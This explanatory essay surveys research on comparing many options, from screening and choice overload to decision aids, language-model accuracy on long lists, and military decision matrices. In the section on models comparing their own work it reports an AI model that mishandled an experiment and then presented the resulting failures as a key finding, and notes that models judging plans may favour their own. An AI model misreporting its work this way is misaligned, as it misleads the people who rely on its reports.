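Screening makes most sense when a cutoff is a real requirement. If a plan must be reversible, dropping the irreversible ones early can't eliminate the best plan, however well they score otherwise. Military staffs use screening criteria this way before they compare courses of action. Screening also makes sense when the reviewer doesn't have time to weigh everything, because in the simulations, eliminating first and then weighing kept most of the accuracy with about two thirds of the work.

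The argument against screening first is that many cutoffs aren't real requirements. Hauser and colleagues report that people happily choose products with features they had earlier called unacceptable. If a reviewer's cutoffs are similarly flexible and a computer applies them strictly, it will remove plans the reviewer would have accepted. In a 2001 study of rental cars, Joffre Swait treated people's stated cutoffs as soft, so missing one counted against a car without ruling it out. This model fitted the choices better, which suggests that people bend their cutoffs but doesn't show that bending them improves their choices.

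The way a reviewer marks options also affects how many get through the screen. In an experiment with four web formats, people ended up with larger consideration sets when they marked only the products they rejected than when they marked only those they would consider. When they had to judge every product, the sets were in between. A likely reason is that products people don't get around to marking stay in the set when they are marking rejections, but drop out when they are marking products to consider. Asking for rejections is an easy way to make a screen more lenient, though the experiment didn't measure how often the sets contained the best product.

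Reviewers could also write down their cutoffs before seeing any plans, so that someone else can challenge them. In a 2009 study by Min Ding and colleagues, people wrote an e-mail telling a friend how to choose a mobile phone for them. One person in Hong Kong set a budget of about $2,000, ruled out pink phones and wanted a camera with at least one megapixel. Rules taken from the e-mails predicted which phones people would consider three weeks later as accurately as rules inferred from their earlier evaluations. So people can state their screens with reasonable accuracy, although the study didn't test whether writing them down improves the choice.

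The reviewer could compare the surviving plans in a new table that includes the screening attributes, so that those attributes don't lose their weight. Conlon (2025) found that telling people the value of a desirable attribute made them pay much more attention to it, even when they already knew the value, but distracted them from other attributes. Showing all the attributes again therefore seems better than repeating only the ones used for screening. Conlon's experiment didn't involve screening, so it is still unknown whether a full table keeps people from neglecting the screening attributes.

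A reviewer could also closely examine a few randomly chosen rejected plans. If one is better than the plan the reviewer was about to approve, at least one cutoff is too strict. None of these studies tried this check, but it addresses the main danger directly, and examining three or four plans would take little time.

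## Does more information make choices worse?

Some consumer researchers have argued that people choose worse when they get more information. If they are right, screening out plans or attributes does more than save a reviewer time. It could improve decisions even when the reviewer has time to read everything. The dispute that followed was mostly about how to measure a good choice. A later claim, that people with too many options choose nothing or like their choice less, is often confused with the claim about worse choices but needs different evidence.

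### A dispute about scoring

In *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load*, Jacoby, Speller and Kohn (1974) found that people given more product information felt more satisfied but made poorer choices. They varied the number of brands and the number of facts about each, using three levels of both, to test the belief, held by many consumer advocates and policymakers in the early 1970s, that more information was always better. Jacoby, Speller and Berning (1974) then ran a replication with 192 housewives, which tended to confirm that people can use only so much information.

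In experiments of this kind, researchers usually ask each person what they want, work out which brand best fits those preferences, and check whether the person chose it. Jacoby and colleagues measured the amount of information by multiplying the number of brands by the number of facts about each, so twelve brands with two facts each counted the same as four brands with six.

Critics including Edward Russo, John Summers and William Wilkie objected almost immediately. Russo called his reply *More Information Is Better* (1974). *Information overload, choice deferral, and moderating role of need for cognition* (Pilli and Mazzon, 2016) summarizes two objections that shaped later research. The first is that adding options and adding attributes affect people differently, so multiplying their numbers together makes no sense. The second is that a random pick is right half the time with 2 options but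 one time in 16 with 16, so the share of correct choices can fall as options are added even if people choose just as skillfully.

Correcting for this is harder than it seems. Suppose a person judges every option with the same care, however many there are, and picks the one that seems best. Each judgment has a random error. The errors and the options' real values both follow bell curves with the same spread.

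| | 2 options | 16 options |
|---|---|---|
| Random picks that find the best option | 50% | 6% |
| This person's picks that find the best option | 75% | about 40% |
| The same, corrected for guessing | .50 | about .35 |
| Relative accuracy | .71 | .71 |
| Value of the chosen option, in standard deviations above average | .40 | 1.25 |

The third row uses the standard correction, (hit rate − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n), where n is the number of options. It still shows a decline, even though the person's judgment is as good as before. With 16 options there are more close rivals, and the person often picks one of them instead of the best. Relative accuracy counts these near misses as partly correct and stays the same. The person also ends up with a much better option on average, because the larger set includes better options. A researcher could therefore report that the extra options made this person's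 choices worse, no different or better, depending on the measure.

Adding attributes gives a cleaner comparison than adding brands, because it doesn't change the odds of guessing right. A random pick among eight brands is right one time in eight however many facts the table shows. Pilli and Mazzon list several studies in which people chose more accurately with more attributes, including Jacoby, Speller and Berning's own replication.

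But this comparison is also difficult because researchers must decide which attributes count toward the best option. Among the manager's four plans, C is best on effectiveness and cost alone, while D is best when all five attributes count. A manager who sees only the first two and picks C is right by the attributes shown but wrong by the full set. If researchers score people only on what they saw, a small table looks easy because the score doesn't include what they missed. If researchers score everyone on the full set, people shown more attributes have an advantage because the others can't use information they don't have.

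### Looking for a limit

In 1982, Naresh Malhotra tried to resolve this question by analyzing the effects of options and attributes separately. According to Pilli and Mazzon, he found that accuracy fell when the number of options rose from 5 to 10, or the number of attributes from 10 to 15, and stayed level beyond those points.

These figures show only which two set sizes the drop occurred between, though they are sometimes treated as the limits of what people can handle. The leveling off suggests that people read a certain amount and ignored the rest. If they had been overwhelmed, more information should have made their choices even worse.

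Other studies disagree about whether extra attributes make choices worse. In his 1982 review, Payne concluded that adding attributes generally makes people's responses more variable and their choices worse, but makes people more confident. He suggested that selective reading might explain the first two effects, because people who read only part of a larger table may read a different part each time. Two studies that used an objective standard of quality, by Debra Scammon in 1977 and by Malhotra and colleagues in 1982, found that extra attributes had no effect on accuracy. Nicholas Lurie found in 2004 that both extra options and extra attributes reduced accuracy.

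Evidence from outside shopping suggests that more information can make decisions worse. In *Information dimension, information overload and decision quality*, Hwang, Lin and Lin combined 31 experiments on predicting which companies would go bankrupt. Decisions got worse both when people received more kinds of information and when they received the same information repeatedly. The second result especially challenges the idea that extra information is at worst useless. Predicting bankruptcy is also closer to judging plans than choosing a detergent is, because whether a company goes bankrupt doesn't depend on the judge's preferences.

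Kevin Keller and Richard Staelin argued in 1987 that researchers had mixed up the quantity of information with its quality. If a table already shows the most important attributes, each new one is probably less important, so the average quality falls as the quantity rises. Keller and Staelin varied the two separately and concluded that people can't protect themselves from overload when too much information is readily available. Whether there was too much depended on both the quantity of information and its average quality.

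Robert Meyer and Eric Johnson argued in *Information Overload and the Nonrobustness of Linear Models* (1989) that Keller and Staelin's statistical method could have produced similar results even if people had an unlimited ability to process information. Keller and Staelin replied in the same issue with *Assessing Biases in Measuring Decision Effectiveness and Information Overload* (1989).

The four plans show one way this kind of mistake can happen. Suppose the manager tells a researcher that the weights are .30, .25, .20, .15 and .10, but actually cares more about effectiveness, and the real weights are .45, .20, .15, .10 and .10. By the real weights, plan B wins by 7.15 to 7.00. The manager correctly picks B, but the researcher, who used the stated weights and got D, records an error. With more options, more plans have close scores, so the same small mistakes in the stated weights will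 cause more correct choices to be recorded as errors.

Part of the trouble is that counting cells is a poor measure of information. Later researchers used entropy, which is higher when an attribute has more different values and when these are spread more evenly across the options:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of options that have value i. If 15 of 16 plans are reversible, the column for reversibility contains .34 bits of information. If 8 are reversible and 8 aren't, it contains 1 bit, though it has 16 cells in both cases. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) reports that studies using entropy have more consistently found that people make less informed choices when it is high. By this measure, a column in which nearly every plan has the same value adds little to the reviewer's burden.

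Jacoby reconsidered in 1984. According to Scheibehenne and colleagues, he concluded that in most real situations people stop taking in information well before they are overloaded. Shoppers can ignore most of what is on a package and still buy a decent detergent, but someone who has to approve a plan and stops reading early leaves some of the risks unread.

### Choosing nothing, or liking the choice less

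The best-known experiments on having too many options measured what people bought and how they rated their choices, not how accurately they chose. In a study published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store, with either 6 or 24 exotic jams. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3 percent of those who stopped there bought a jam, compared with 30 percent at the smaller one. In another experiment, people who chose from 30 chocolates rated their choice 5.5 out of 7, while those who chose from 6 rated theirs 6.3. When offered a box of chocolates instead of money for taking part, 12 percent of those who chose from 30 accepted, compared with 48 percent of those who chose from 6.

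This effect is called choice overload. It conflicts with standard economic theory, in which an extra option can't make someone who was going to buy decide not to. It also conflicts with most retailers' experience. When stores cut the number of products, sales sometimes rose but more often fell or stayed the same.

Attempts to repeat the famous results failed. Scheibehenne ran the jam experiment with 504 people in an upscale German supermarket and found practically no difference between small and large selections. Greifeneder found no difference with exotic chocolates, and a version with jelly beans also failed to reproduce the effect.

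Scheibehenne and colleagues then combined 50 experiments, many of them unpublished, with 5,036 people in total. The experiments compared smaller sets, with 7 options on average, to larger ones, with 34. People did worse with more options by an average of .02 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −.09 to .12 (negative values mean they did better). Published experiments found more overload than unpublished ones, and earlier experiments found more than later ones, which suggests that surprising results were easier to publish.

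The average effect is near zero, but the results varied more than chance would explain. If the estimated spread is right and the true effects follow a bell curve, 95 percent of them would lie between about −.66 and .70. More options would then leave people clearly worse off in some situations and clearly better off in others. The spread shrinks a lot without the six highest and six lowest results, but dropping the extremes always makes results look more alike, so we can't tell from this check how much the effect really varies.

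The most relevant experiments for plans varied the number of attributes as well. Greifeneder, Scheibehenne and Kleber had people choose among 6 or 30 products described on few or many attributes:

| Effect of going from 6 to 30 options | Few attributes | Many attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Pencils (1 or 6 attributes) | −.12 | .81 |
| MP3 players (4 or 9 attributes) | −.28 | .54 |

In small experiments with consistent results, more options reduced satisfaction only when people had many attributes to compare. These results suggest that a single limit on the number of options would be misleading, since it is easy to choose from thirty pencils that differ only in color.

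The effect of having more options also depends on whether people know what they want. Three studies by Alexander Chernev compared small and large sets of options (4 or 16 in two studies, 6 or 24 in the third). With the larger set, people without a clear ideal stood by their choice less firmly (effects of .72, .57 and .47), while people with a clear ideal stood by it more firmly (−.36, −.33 and −.28). Reviewers may therefore cope better with a long list of plans if they decide what they want from a plan before they see any. However, the studies measured how firmly people stood by their choices, not how good the choices were.

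In other experiments, people experienced overload when they were short of time or knew they would have to justify their choice, and both are common when someone has to approve plans. One measured effect of time pressure was very large (1.21), but only 21 people were in that condition. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman sorted the factors that make overload more likely into four groups: a complex set of options, a difficult task, uncertain preferences and the person's goal in choosing.

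Pilli and Mazzon tried to make overload unlikely by picking a kind of product that participants cared about and asking them to say what they wanted before choosing. Each participant then made 17 choices from sets with 4, 8 or 12 options and 4, 8 or 12 attributes, and could always decline to choose. They still found signs of overload in how often participants declined, and the number of options and the number of attributes had different effects.

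For plans, though, declining to choose isn't necessarily a failure. A shop loses a sale when a customer walks away from 24 jams, but a manager who rejects all twelve plans and asks for better ones may have made the right decision. An experiment that counts every refusal as harm would misclassify such decisions.

### Long lists of candidates

In several experiments and real elections, candidates near the top of the ballot gained a larger advantage when there were more candidates. In a survey experiment on the streets of Brazil, people were more likely to vote for someone of their own race when they saw 12 candidates than when they saw 3, perhaps because noticing a candidate's race takes less time than reading about their policies.

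People at a polling place are usually in a hurry, so Haruhara (2026), in *Candidate Set Size and Voting Behavior*, studied a decision they can make at leisure. Before municipal elections in Tokyo, every household gets a pamphlet in which the candidates describe themselves and their policies, and a lottery decides who appears on which page. The study covers 165 elections held between 1987 and 2023, with 25 to 82 candidates each. Because of the lottery, front-page candidates should on average be no better than the others, but they were 4.0 percentage points more likely to win than candidates on the inner pages.

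A hotly contested election might attract both more candidates and more attentive voters, so the number of candidates isn't random. Haruhara addressed this by using the pamphlet's length. Each municipality has fixed rules for how many candidates go on a page, so within a municipality the number of pages depends only on the number of candidates. Each added candidate increased the front-page advantage by .32 points, or 8 percent of its usual size, through the extra pages. The back-page advantage did not reliably change.

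Haruhara concludes that voters simplify more when there are more candidates, even with days to decide. The result could also come from voters who never change how they read. Suppose a voter always reads the front page and one other page at random. Each of the other pages has a one-in-three chance of being read in a four-page pamphlet, but only a one-in-seven chance in an eight-page pamphlet. The front page's advantage grows even though the voter reads as much as before. Either way, more candidates go unread, which is what matters to someone relying on the voter to consider them all.

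The study shows that candidates who appear first have an advantage even when voters have plenty of time. It doesn't show how much worse the voters chose by their own standards, and it includes no elections with fewer than 25 candidates. A long list of plans could give the first plan the same advantage, so it would be sensible to put the plans in random order, or at least not to let someone who prefers one of them decide the order.

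### Why no single number marks overload

The best-supported harm from extra options is that people find the best one less often. For anyone who makes mistakes, this can begin with the third option. It doesn't necessarily mean they end up with a worse option. Extra attributes have improved accuracy in some studies and reduced it in others. The most specific figure is Malhotra's, which shows a drop in accuracy between 10 and 15 attributes. Satisfaction doesn't change on average between about 7 and 34 options, but it can fall when people have many attributes to compare, little time or no clear idea of what they want.

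A simple calculation shows why the harmful number of options moves around. Suppose a reviewer divides a fixed amount of time equally among n plans, so that each added plan makes the judgment of every other plan less precise. If the reviewer picks the plan that seems best, its average value is

eₙ / √(1 + nc)

in standard deviations above the average plan. As before, eₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. The number c is the variance of the reviewer's error after spending all the time on one plan, divided by the variance of the plans' real values. More time makes c smaller.

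| Plans compared | Little time (c = 2) | Four times as much (c = .5) | Twenty times as much (c = .1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .25 | .40 | .52 |
| 4 | .34 | .59 | .87 |
| 8 | .35 | .64 | 1.06 |
| 16 | .31 | .59 | 1.10 |
| 32 | .26 | .50 | 1.01 |

Adding plans helps at first and then does harm. The best number of plans is 6 when time is short, 7 with four times as much time, and 13 with twenty times as much. These figures depend on the assumptions and aren't recommendations, but any real limit should also depend on how long a reviewer has and how hard each plan is to judge. The number of attributes matters too, because a plan with ten takes longer to judge than one with three.

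The losses in the calculation happen only because the reviewer spreads the time over every plan. A reviewer with little time does better by ignoring most of a long list, as in the earlier calculation by Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote. Here, picking 6 of the 32 plans at random and comparing only those gives .35, compared with .26 for glancing at all 32.

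## Can a machine do the comparing?

Most of the steps in full weighing are reading, multiplying and adding, which a computer can do for hundreds of plans in an instant. A reviewer with the right software might not need shortcuts. How the reviewer chooses depends largely on which steps the software takes over, because people tend to choose in whatever way it makes easiest. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can do the whole comparison and explain it in prose, but they also become less accurate as the list gets longer.

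### What each aid takes over

Online shops offer tools for filtering, sorting and comparing products, and *Do online shops support customers' decision strategies by interactive information management tools?* notes that these tools support different strategies. A filter hides every option that fails a cutoff. With one command, the manager can ask for plans that score at least 6 on effectiveness, and the computer checks the scores and drops plan D. Sorting by effectiveness puts plan A at the top, so the manager can follow the lexicographic rule with one click. A side-by-side table saves the manager from searching for scores and remembering them. With a weighted scoring tool, the manager enters a weight for each attribute, and the computer calculates the totals and ranks the plans.

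| Aid | Steps it makes cheap | Strategy it favors | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Checking a cutoff and dropping options | Elimination by aspects, conjunctive rule | Chooses attributes and cutoffs |
| Sorting | Finding the best value on one attribute | Lexicographic rule | Chooses the attribute |
| Side-by-side table | Finding and rereading values | None in particular | Compares and weighs |
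| Weighted scoring | Multiplying, adding and comparing totals | Weighted additive rule | Sets the weights |
| Language model | Potentially every step | Often unclear from the answer | Checks the comparison |

Comparing the four plans by hand took 79 steps with the weighted additive rule and 47 with elimination by aspects. With a scoring tool, the manager can apply the weighted additive rule by entering five weights and reading the name at the top of the list. Elimination with a filter still requires picking three attributes and entering three cutoffs, so it no longer saves much work, and the main reason for preferring it is gone. But if the software offers only filters and sorting, elimination becomes even easier while the weighted additive rule stays as laborious as before.

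### A recommendation agent and a comparison table

In *Consumer Decision Making in Online Shopping Environments*, Häubl and Trifts (2000) tested two aids in a simulated online store. A recommendation agent helped shoppers screen products. They entered how important each attribute was to them and the lowest values they would accept, and the agent gave them a personal list of recommended products. For the closer look after screening, a comparison matrix let shoppers put several products into a table and sort them by any attribute.

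Shoppers who used the agent searched through less information, considered fewer but better products, and made better purchases. Seven percent of them chose a dominated product, compared with 35 percent of shoppers who had no help. The matrix also led shoppers to consider fewer but better products, though it improved their choices on only some measures.

Avoiding dominated products is an easy test for an agent that ranks by weighted total. Whatever positive weights the shopper enters, a dominated product scores lower than the product that dominates it, so it can't come first. The experiment is good evidence that an agent protects people from clear mistakes. The figures on dominated products don't show whether it helps them choose among good options, which is the harder problem for a manager whose plans all look reasonable.

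People also tend to follow an agent's advice. Senecal and Nantel found in 2004 that people who used a recommendation agent bought the recommended products twice as often as people who received no recommendations. This tendency is useful if the agent's ranking fits the person's preferences, since they can ignore most of the options and lose very little, but it leads them to worse options if the ranking fits badly.

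### People use aids to save effort

Todd and Benbasat (1992) reported in *The Use of Information in Decision-Making* that experiments had not supported what designers of decision aids had long assumed, that people would use the extra computing power to analyze problems in more depth and therefore decide better. Results had often been contradictory, as Todd and Benbasat (1991) had already noted in *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Computer Based Decision Aids*, and the field had no strong theory to predict what an aid would do.

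Todd (1988), in *An experimental investigation of the impact of computer based decision aids*, describes three experiments in which people thought aloud as they chose. With or without an aid, people chose from 5 or 10 options in the first experiment and from 10 or 20 in the second. The aid changed people's strategies but had no significant effect on how much information they processed. In the second experiment, almost everyone with the aid used elimination by aspects, while people without it used the conjunctive rule. Todd looked for an explanation in the effort each strategy takes.

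The aid had moved people from one of these rules to the other, presumably because the computer made it easy to check a whole column at once. Both rules are noncompensatory, so people were still dropping options without trading good points against bad. The two rules even leave the same options if a person applies the same cutoffs to the same attributes.

These results could mean that people care mainly about saving effort, or that the aid gave too little help with adding up the differences between options. For the third experiment, Todd therefore changed the aid to give more help with adding and less with elimination. There was some evidence that people used additive strategies once these took little enough effort. People who eliminated options also changed their method to whichever one the aid made easiest.

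In 2000 Todd and Benbasat proposed, as a general rule, that an aid should lead people to a more accurate strategy if it makes that strategy at least as easy as the simpler one. *Evaluating the Impact of DSS, Cognitive Effort, and Incentives on Strategy Selection*, another of their papers, examines how designers can use this to guide people to weigh their options more fully.

Chu and Spires (2000) objected that saving effort isn't enough to explain a change of strategy, because people also consider how good a decision each strategy leads to. Suppose an aid does only the manager's 20 multiplications. Full weighing then takes 59 steps, still 12 more than elimination. If effort were all that mattered, the manager would keep eliminating plans. But a manager who knows that the 12 extra steps raise relative accuracy from .68 to 1 might decide to weigh the plans fully. The two views differ most for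 aids like this one, which make full weighing easier but still harder than elimination. When a tool calculates all the totals, people should use the totals under both views.

The safest assumption for someone designing a review screen is that reviewers will do what the screen makes easy. If it has filters but no totals, even conscientious reviewers will probably choose by elimination. This is an extrapolation, since the participants in these experiments were choosing for themselves from at most 20 options, not approving plans.

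### Long lists are hard for language models too

A language model can read the plans themselves, whereas a scoring tool needs a finished table, so a reviewer might ask the model which plan is best. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, tested how well this works as the number of options grows. They gave models from the Qwen3, Gemma, Llama and Phi families between 5 and 160 options, exactly one of which was correct. The tasks included picking the passage that helps answer a question and picking the right diagnosis for a hospital patient. An additional test with up to 640 diagnoses included OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

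| Model | Task | Correct with 5 options | Correct with 160 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Passages | 88.0% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Passages | 95.3% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | Passages | 99.3% | 91.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Diagnoses | 85.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Diagnoses | 98.5% | 77.5% |

With 640 diagnoses to choose from, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 49.0 percent, and the three smaller models in that test were right 0 to 9 percent of the time. Asking models to reason step by step or criticize their own answers sometimes raised accuracy, but it still fell as options were added.

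Longer prompts don't explain the decline. When Lin and colleagues added up to 7,520 tokens (words or pieces of words) of irrelevant text without adding options, accuracy usually changed by only a few percentage points, and sometimes rose.

We should expect part of the decline from any judge who makes mistakes, as in the earlier calculation with 2 and 16 options. Lin and colleagues argue that there is another cause, because the models' confidence in the correct answer fell much faster than their confidence in the strongest wrong one. This is hard to interpret, since a model's probabilities must add up to 1 and adding options leaves less for each one on average.

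The effect of order is clearer evidence of a flaw, because the correct answers were spread evenly through the lists. With 160 diagnoses, an unbiased model would choose from the first fifth of the list about 20 percent of the time. Llama-3.1-8B did so 81 percent of the time, Phi-4-mini 69 percent and Qwen3-30B 46 percent. The pattern remained when the researchers numbered the options in reverse, so the models weren't just choosing low numbers. The correct answer was also less likely to displace an earlier favorite when the researchers inserted it late in a list.

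Lin and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the model picks a winner from each small group of options, and the winners compete in further rounds. In the second, the model sees the full list in several random orders and then chooses among its own picks. For Llama-3.1-8B with 160 passages, the results were:

| Method | Correct | Average calls to the model | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through the list | 57.5% | 1 | 2.5 |
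| Small groups | 71.0% | 42 | 6.0 |
| Shuffled orders | 76.5% | 5.8 | 8.7 |

The paper describes the gain from both methods as roughly 20 percentage points for both passages and diagnoses. But it reports that shuffling averaged only 54.4 percent over five repetitions with different random orders, apparently with the same model, task and number of options. That would be no improvement, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The benefit of shuffling is uncertain until someone repeats the test.

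Comparing options in small groups has the same weakness as screening, since a good option that loses in an early round is not considered again. The correct answer reached the final round less often as the number of options grew. Groups of 10 or 20 worked better than smaller ones.

These results carry over only partly to the strongest current models. The newest model Lin and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4, was far more accurate than the small models. Newer models will probably lose less accuracy, but we don't know how much less. A reviewer with a dozen plans is also near the low end of the range tested, where GPT-5.4 made few mistakes. But a plan is much longer than the passages and diagnoses in these tests, which averaged around 100 tokens, and there may be no single correct plan.

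A model may also change its method as a problem grows. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, had models work out which two of 3 to 16 variables determined a result. The models mostly tested one pair after another when there were few variables, and increasingly eliminated pairs that conflicted with the evidence as the number grew. That elimination is harmless because a pair that conflicts with the evidence is wrong, whereas a plan that fails a cutoff may still be the best. The change in method is still a reason to ask a model which plans it dropped, and why, before relying on its comparison.

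### A chatbot or a dashboard

Even if the model is accurate, a person has to use its answers. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 managers in manufacturing and related industries three tasks using data from a simulated factory. Some managers could ask a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o about the data, while the others used a dashboard with charts, filters and other views of it. The easiest task was to find the day with the lowest consumption, and the later ones required managers to combine more information.

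| Task | Accuracy, chatbot | Accuracy, dashboard | Time, chatbot | Time, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93% | 86% | 81 s | 118 s |
| Middle | 87% | 83% | 209 s | 181 s |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% | 380 s | 339 s |

The chatbot's advantage in accuracy shrank reliably from the easiest task to the hardest, where the dashboard did slightly better, though that difference could be due to chance. Managers who used the chatbot also reported less mental effort. This gap narrowed by more than half but remained on the hardest task, even though the chatbot users were no more accurate there. A comparison that feels easier may therefore be no more accurate.

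Figliè and colleagues suggest that a chatbot saves people from searching, while a dashboard keeps everything visible for comparing and checking. They recommend combining the two. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the dashboard users may have caught up partly because they had learned to use the dashboard. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and a newer one might have kept the chatbot ahead for longer. But even with a better model, answers in a conversation still arrive one after another, which makes it harder to see several plans at once.

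### When a model compares its own work

A model that both writes plans and ranks them may favor its own, as language models used as judges often do. This does the most harm when a person's plan is better, which may well happen. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A manager who asks a model to compare its plans with a colleague's should therefore not treat the ranking as neutral. Hiding who wrote each plan might not help, because the model may favor plans written in its own style.

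A model can also misread its own mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of tests in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An error like this in one column of a table would carry into the weighted totals even if the arithmetic were correct.

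The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that require judgment. This suggests dividing the work so that a language model drafts the table, ordinary software calculates the totals, and the reviewer checks the scores against the plans. The reviewer then at least knows which rule produced the ranking, which is hard to tell from a comparison written in prose.

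### Can people say what their weights are?

The quality of a scoring tool's recommendations depends on the weights people enter. The evidence so far suggests that people know roughly what matters to them, but not in exact numbers. The phone buyers' own procedures reproduced about 70 percent of their choices, but in the traffic safety problem people's weights changed depending on whether they were choosing or matching. A tool that asks for weights may therefore recommend an option the person wouldn't have chosen, and neither the weights nor the person's choice is necessarily wrong.

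The usual methods for finding people's weights come from decision analysis. They assume people are willing to put in time and effort, and that they know the attributes and the range of values on offer. The range matters because many tools give the best value in each column a 10 and the worst a 0. If the plans cost between $1 million and $9 million, ten points represent $8 million. If the next set of plans costs between $4.9 million and $5.1 million, ten points represent only $200,000. A manager who keeps the same weight for cost would then treat each dollar saved as 40 times as important as before. Swing weighting avoids this because people set each weight by judging how much it is worth to go from the worst value to the best on that attribute.

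Some researchers doubt that people have fixed weights to report. They think people form their preferences while looking at the options, so asking for weights at the start is too early. Some recommendation systems instead show an option and let the person ask for a similar one with a change, such as a lower price, then repeat this until the person is satisfied. This helps people discover what they want, but they see only a few options at a time, and the first ones they see may influence their final choice.

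A simpler safeguard is to have the software show how far the weights can change before a different plan wins. With the manager's weights, plan D leads B by 7.60 to 7.25. If the manager raises the weight of effectiveness from .30 and lowers the others in proportion, D stays ahead until about .40, B wins from there to about .66, and A wins above that. A manager who is sure that effectiveness deserves less than .40 can accept D without choosing an exact weight. If .35 and .45 both seem reasonable, the choice between D and B depends on a judgment that the software can't make.

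### What the table leaves out

Someone also has to decide which attributes belong in the table. Suppose plan D depends on a single supplier and B doesn't, but no column shows this. Checking the existing twenty scores, however carefully, wouldn't reveal the omission. If the manager adds a column for resistance to supplier failure, gives it a weight of .10, and reduces the other weights by a tenth, D's lead over B shrinks from .35 to .315. B then wins if it scores at least four points higher than D on the new attribute.

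A reviewer can easily ask a language model to suggest missing attributes, but if the same model wrote the plans, it may overlook the same risks in both the plans and the table. Before looking at the table, the reviewer could write down how each plan might fail, and then check whether the table has a column for each kind of failure. This takes more thought than entering weights, and software that shows a finished ranking makes it easy to skip.

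## How do military staffs compare courses of action?

Armies were comparing complex plans in tables long before software could do it. A staff typically gives its commander a few detailed plans, a table of their strengths and weaknesses, and a recommendation, and the commander then approves one plan. Armies call these plans courses of action and their attributes evaluation criteria. The manager with plans A to D is in much the same position as the commander. Officers and researchers have argued for decades about whether comparing several plans is worth the time.

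### From a mission to a recommendation

The U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (FM 5-0, 2022) is a planning manual. *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), an Army guide for staff officers, explains the planning process step by step.

After studying the mission, the staff develops courses of action. For each one, planners choose the main action and the actions that support it, assign units, and check that supplies will last. To pass screening, a plan must be feasible (the unit has the resources), acceptable (the likely gain justifies the losses), suitable (it accomplishes the mission), distinguishable (it differs in substance from the other plans) and complete (it covers the mission from start to finish). Requiring plans to be distinguishable keeps the staff from offering the commander several versions of the same idea.

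The staff then war-games the plans that pass. The intelligence officer plays the enemy commander and tries to win, while other officers check whether their part of the plan would work. For example, logistics officers look for shortages, and the surgeon helps estimate casualties. These estimates can go into a decision matrix, a table of each plan's raw figures and scores on attributes the commander has approved. The staff recommends a plan, but the commander can choose another, change one or reject them all. The staff analyzes any plan the commander changes, and develops new plans if the commander rejects them all.

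The commander decides how many plans the staff develops. Brender (2025), in *Risk-Decision Methodology*, says three is standard. Brender, a retired Army major who has taught the process, complains that staffs often develop the one plan the commander already wants and add two "throwaways", which leaves the commander with only one real option.

When time is short, the commander can ask for fewer plans or tell the staff which one to develop. Staffs also skip steps. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026) reports that when division headquarters rehearse for a major war, Army observers typically see plans go from development straight to the selection of targets, without a war game. Harrell thinks a properly staffed planning cell could complete every step in about two days, but that doing so daily is unrealistic, especially for more than one plan. So even a large professional staff can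 struggle to examine two or three plans thoroughly, mainly because war-gaming takes far more time than reading a table.

### A small decision matrix

Suppose a staff is comparing three routes to a bridge (the figures are invented). Each cell also shows the route's rank on that attribute.

| Route | Expected casualties | Hours to the bridge | Gallons of fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 (1st) | 12 (3rd) | 5,200 (2nd) |
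| Center | 42 (2nd) | 8 (1st) | 5,000 (1st) |
| South | 50 (3rd) | 9 (2nd) | 7,000 (3rd) |

Marine Corps University's *6-16 Rank Comparison* teaches staffs to add up each plan's ranks and favor the lowest total. Center wins with 4, ahead of North with 6 and South with 8. If some attributes matter more, the staff multiplies their ranks by a weight. With a weight of 2 on casualties and 1 on the others, Center still wins, with 6 to North's 7. With a casualty weight of 4, North wins, with 9 to Center's 10. The two plans tie at a weight of 3, so the recommendation depends on whether casualties matter slightly less or slightly more than three times as much as fuel, which would be hard to prove.

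In a 2016 *Army Chemical Review* article on decision matrices, Army captain Schropfer warned of two mistakes. Because the lowest total wins, some staffs give important attributes small weights when they should give them large ones. Others make one weight so large that the remaining attributes can't affect the result. With two plans, ranks differ by only one place, so an attribute that weighs more than all the others combined always decides, as in a lexicographic rule. Schropfer recommends keeping the largest weight at least 1 below the sum of the others.

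This limit is easy to break with few attributes. Brender prefers three and suggests that one might count two or three times as much as another. But with weights of 3, 1 and 1, the first attribute settles every choice between two plans. With more plans, ranks can differ by more than one place, so an attribute needs a larger weight to settle every choice. For n plans, it is certain to do so only if its weight is more than n − 1 times the sum of the others. For the three routes, with the other two weights still at 1, that means a weight above 4.

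Ranks also hide the size of differences. Center ranks second on casualties, with 42 to North's 10, and North ranks second on fuel, with 5,200 gallons to Center's 5,000. Both gaps count as one place, even though the first is much larger. Brender gives the example of two ways to stop enemy air defenses from firing. Artillery ranks first and deception second, but a commander might want to know that artillery would give sixty minutes of safety and deception only thirty. The U.S. Army guide similarly warns that comparing by rank can treat a gallon of fuel as equal to a casualty.

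One remedy is to give the best plan on each attribute 100 points and the worst 0, and score the others proportionally in between. North then gets 100 for casualties, 0 for time and 90 for fuel, while Center gets 20, 100 and 100. With casualties counting double, North wins 290 to 240, whereas Center won when ranks were used with the same weights.

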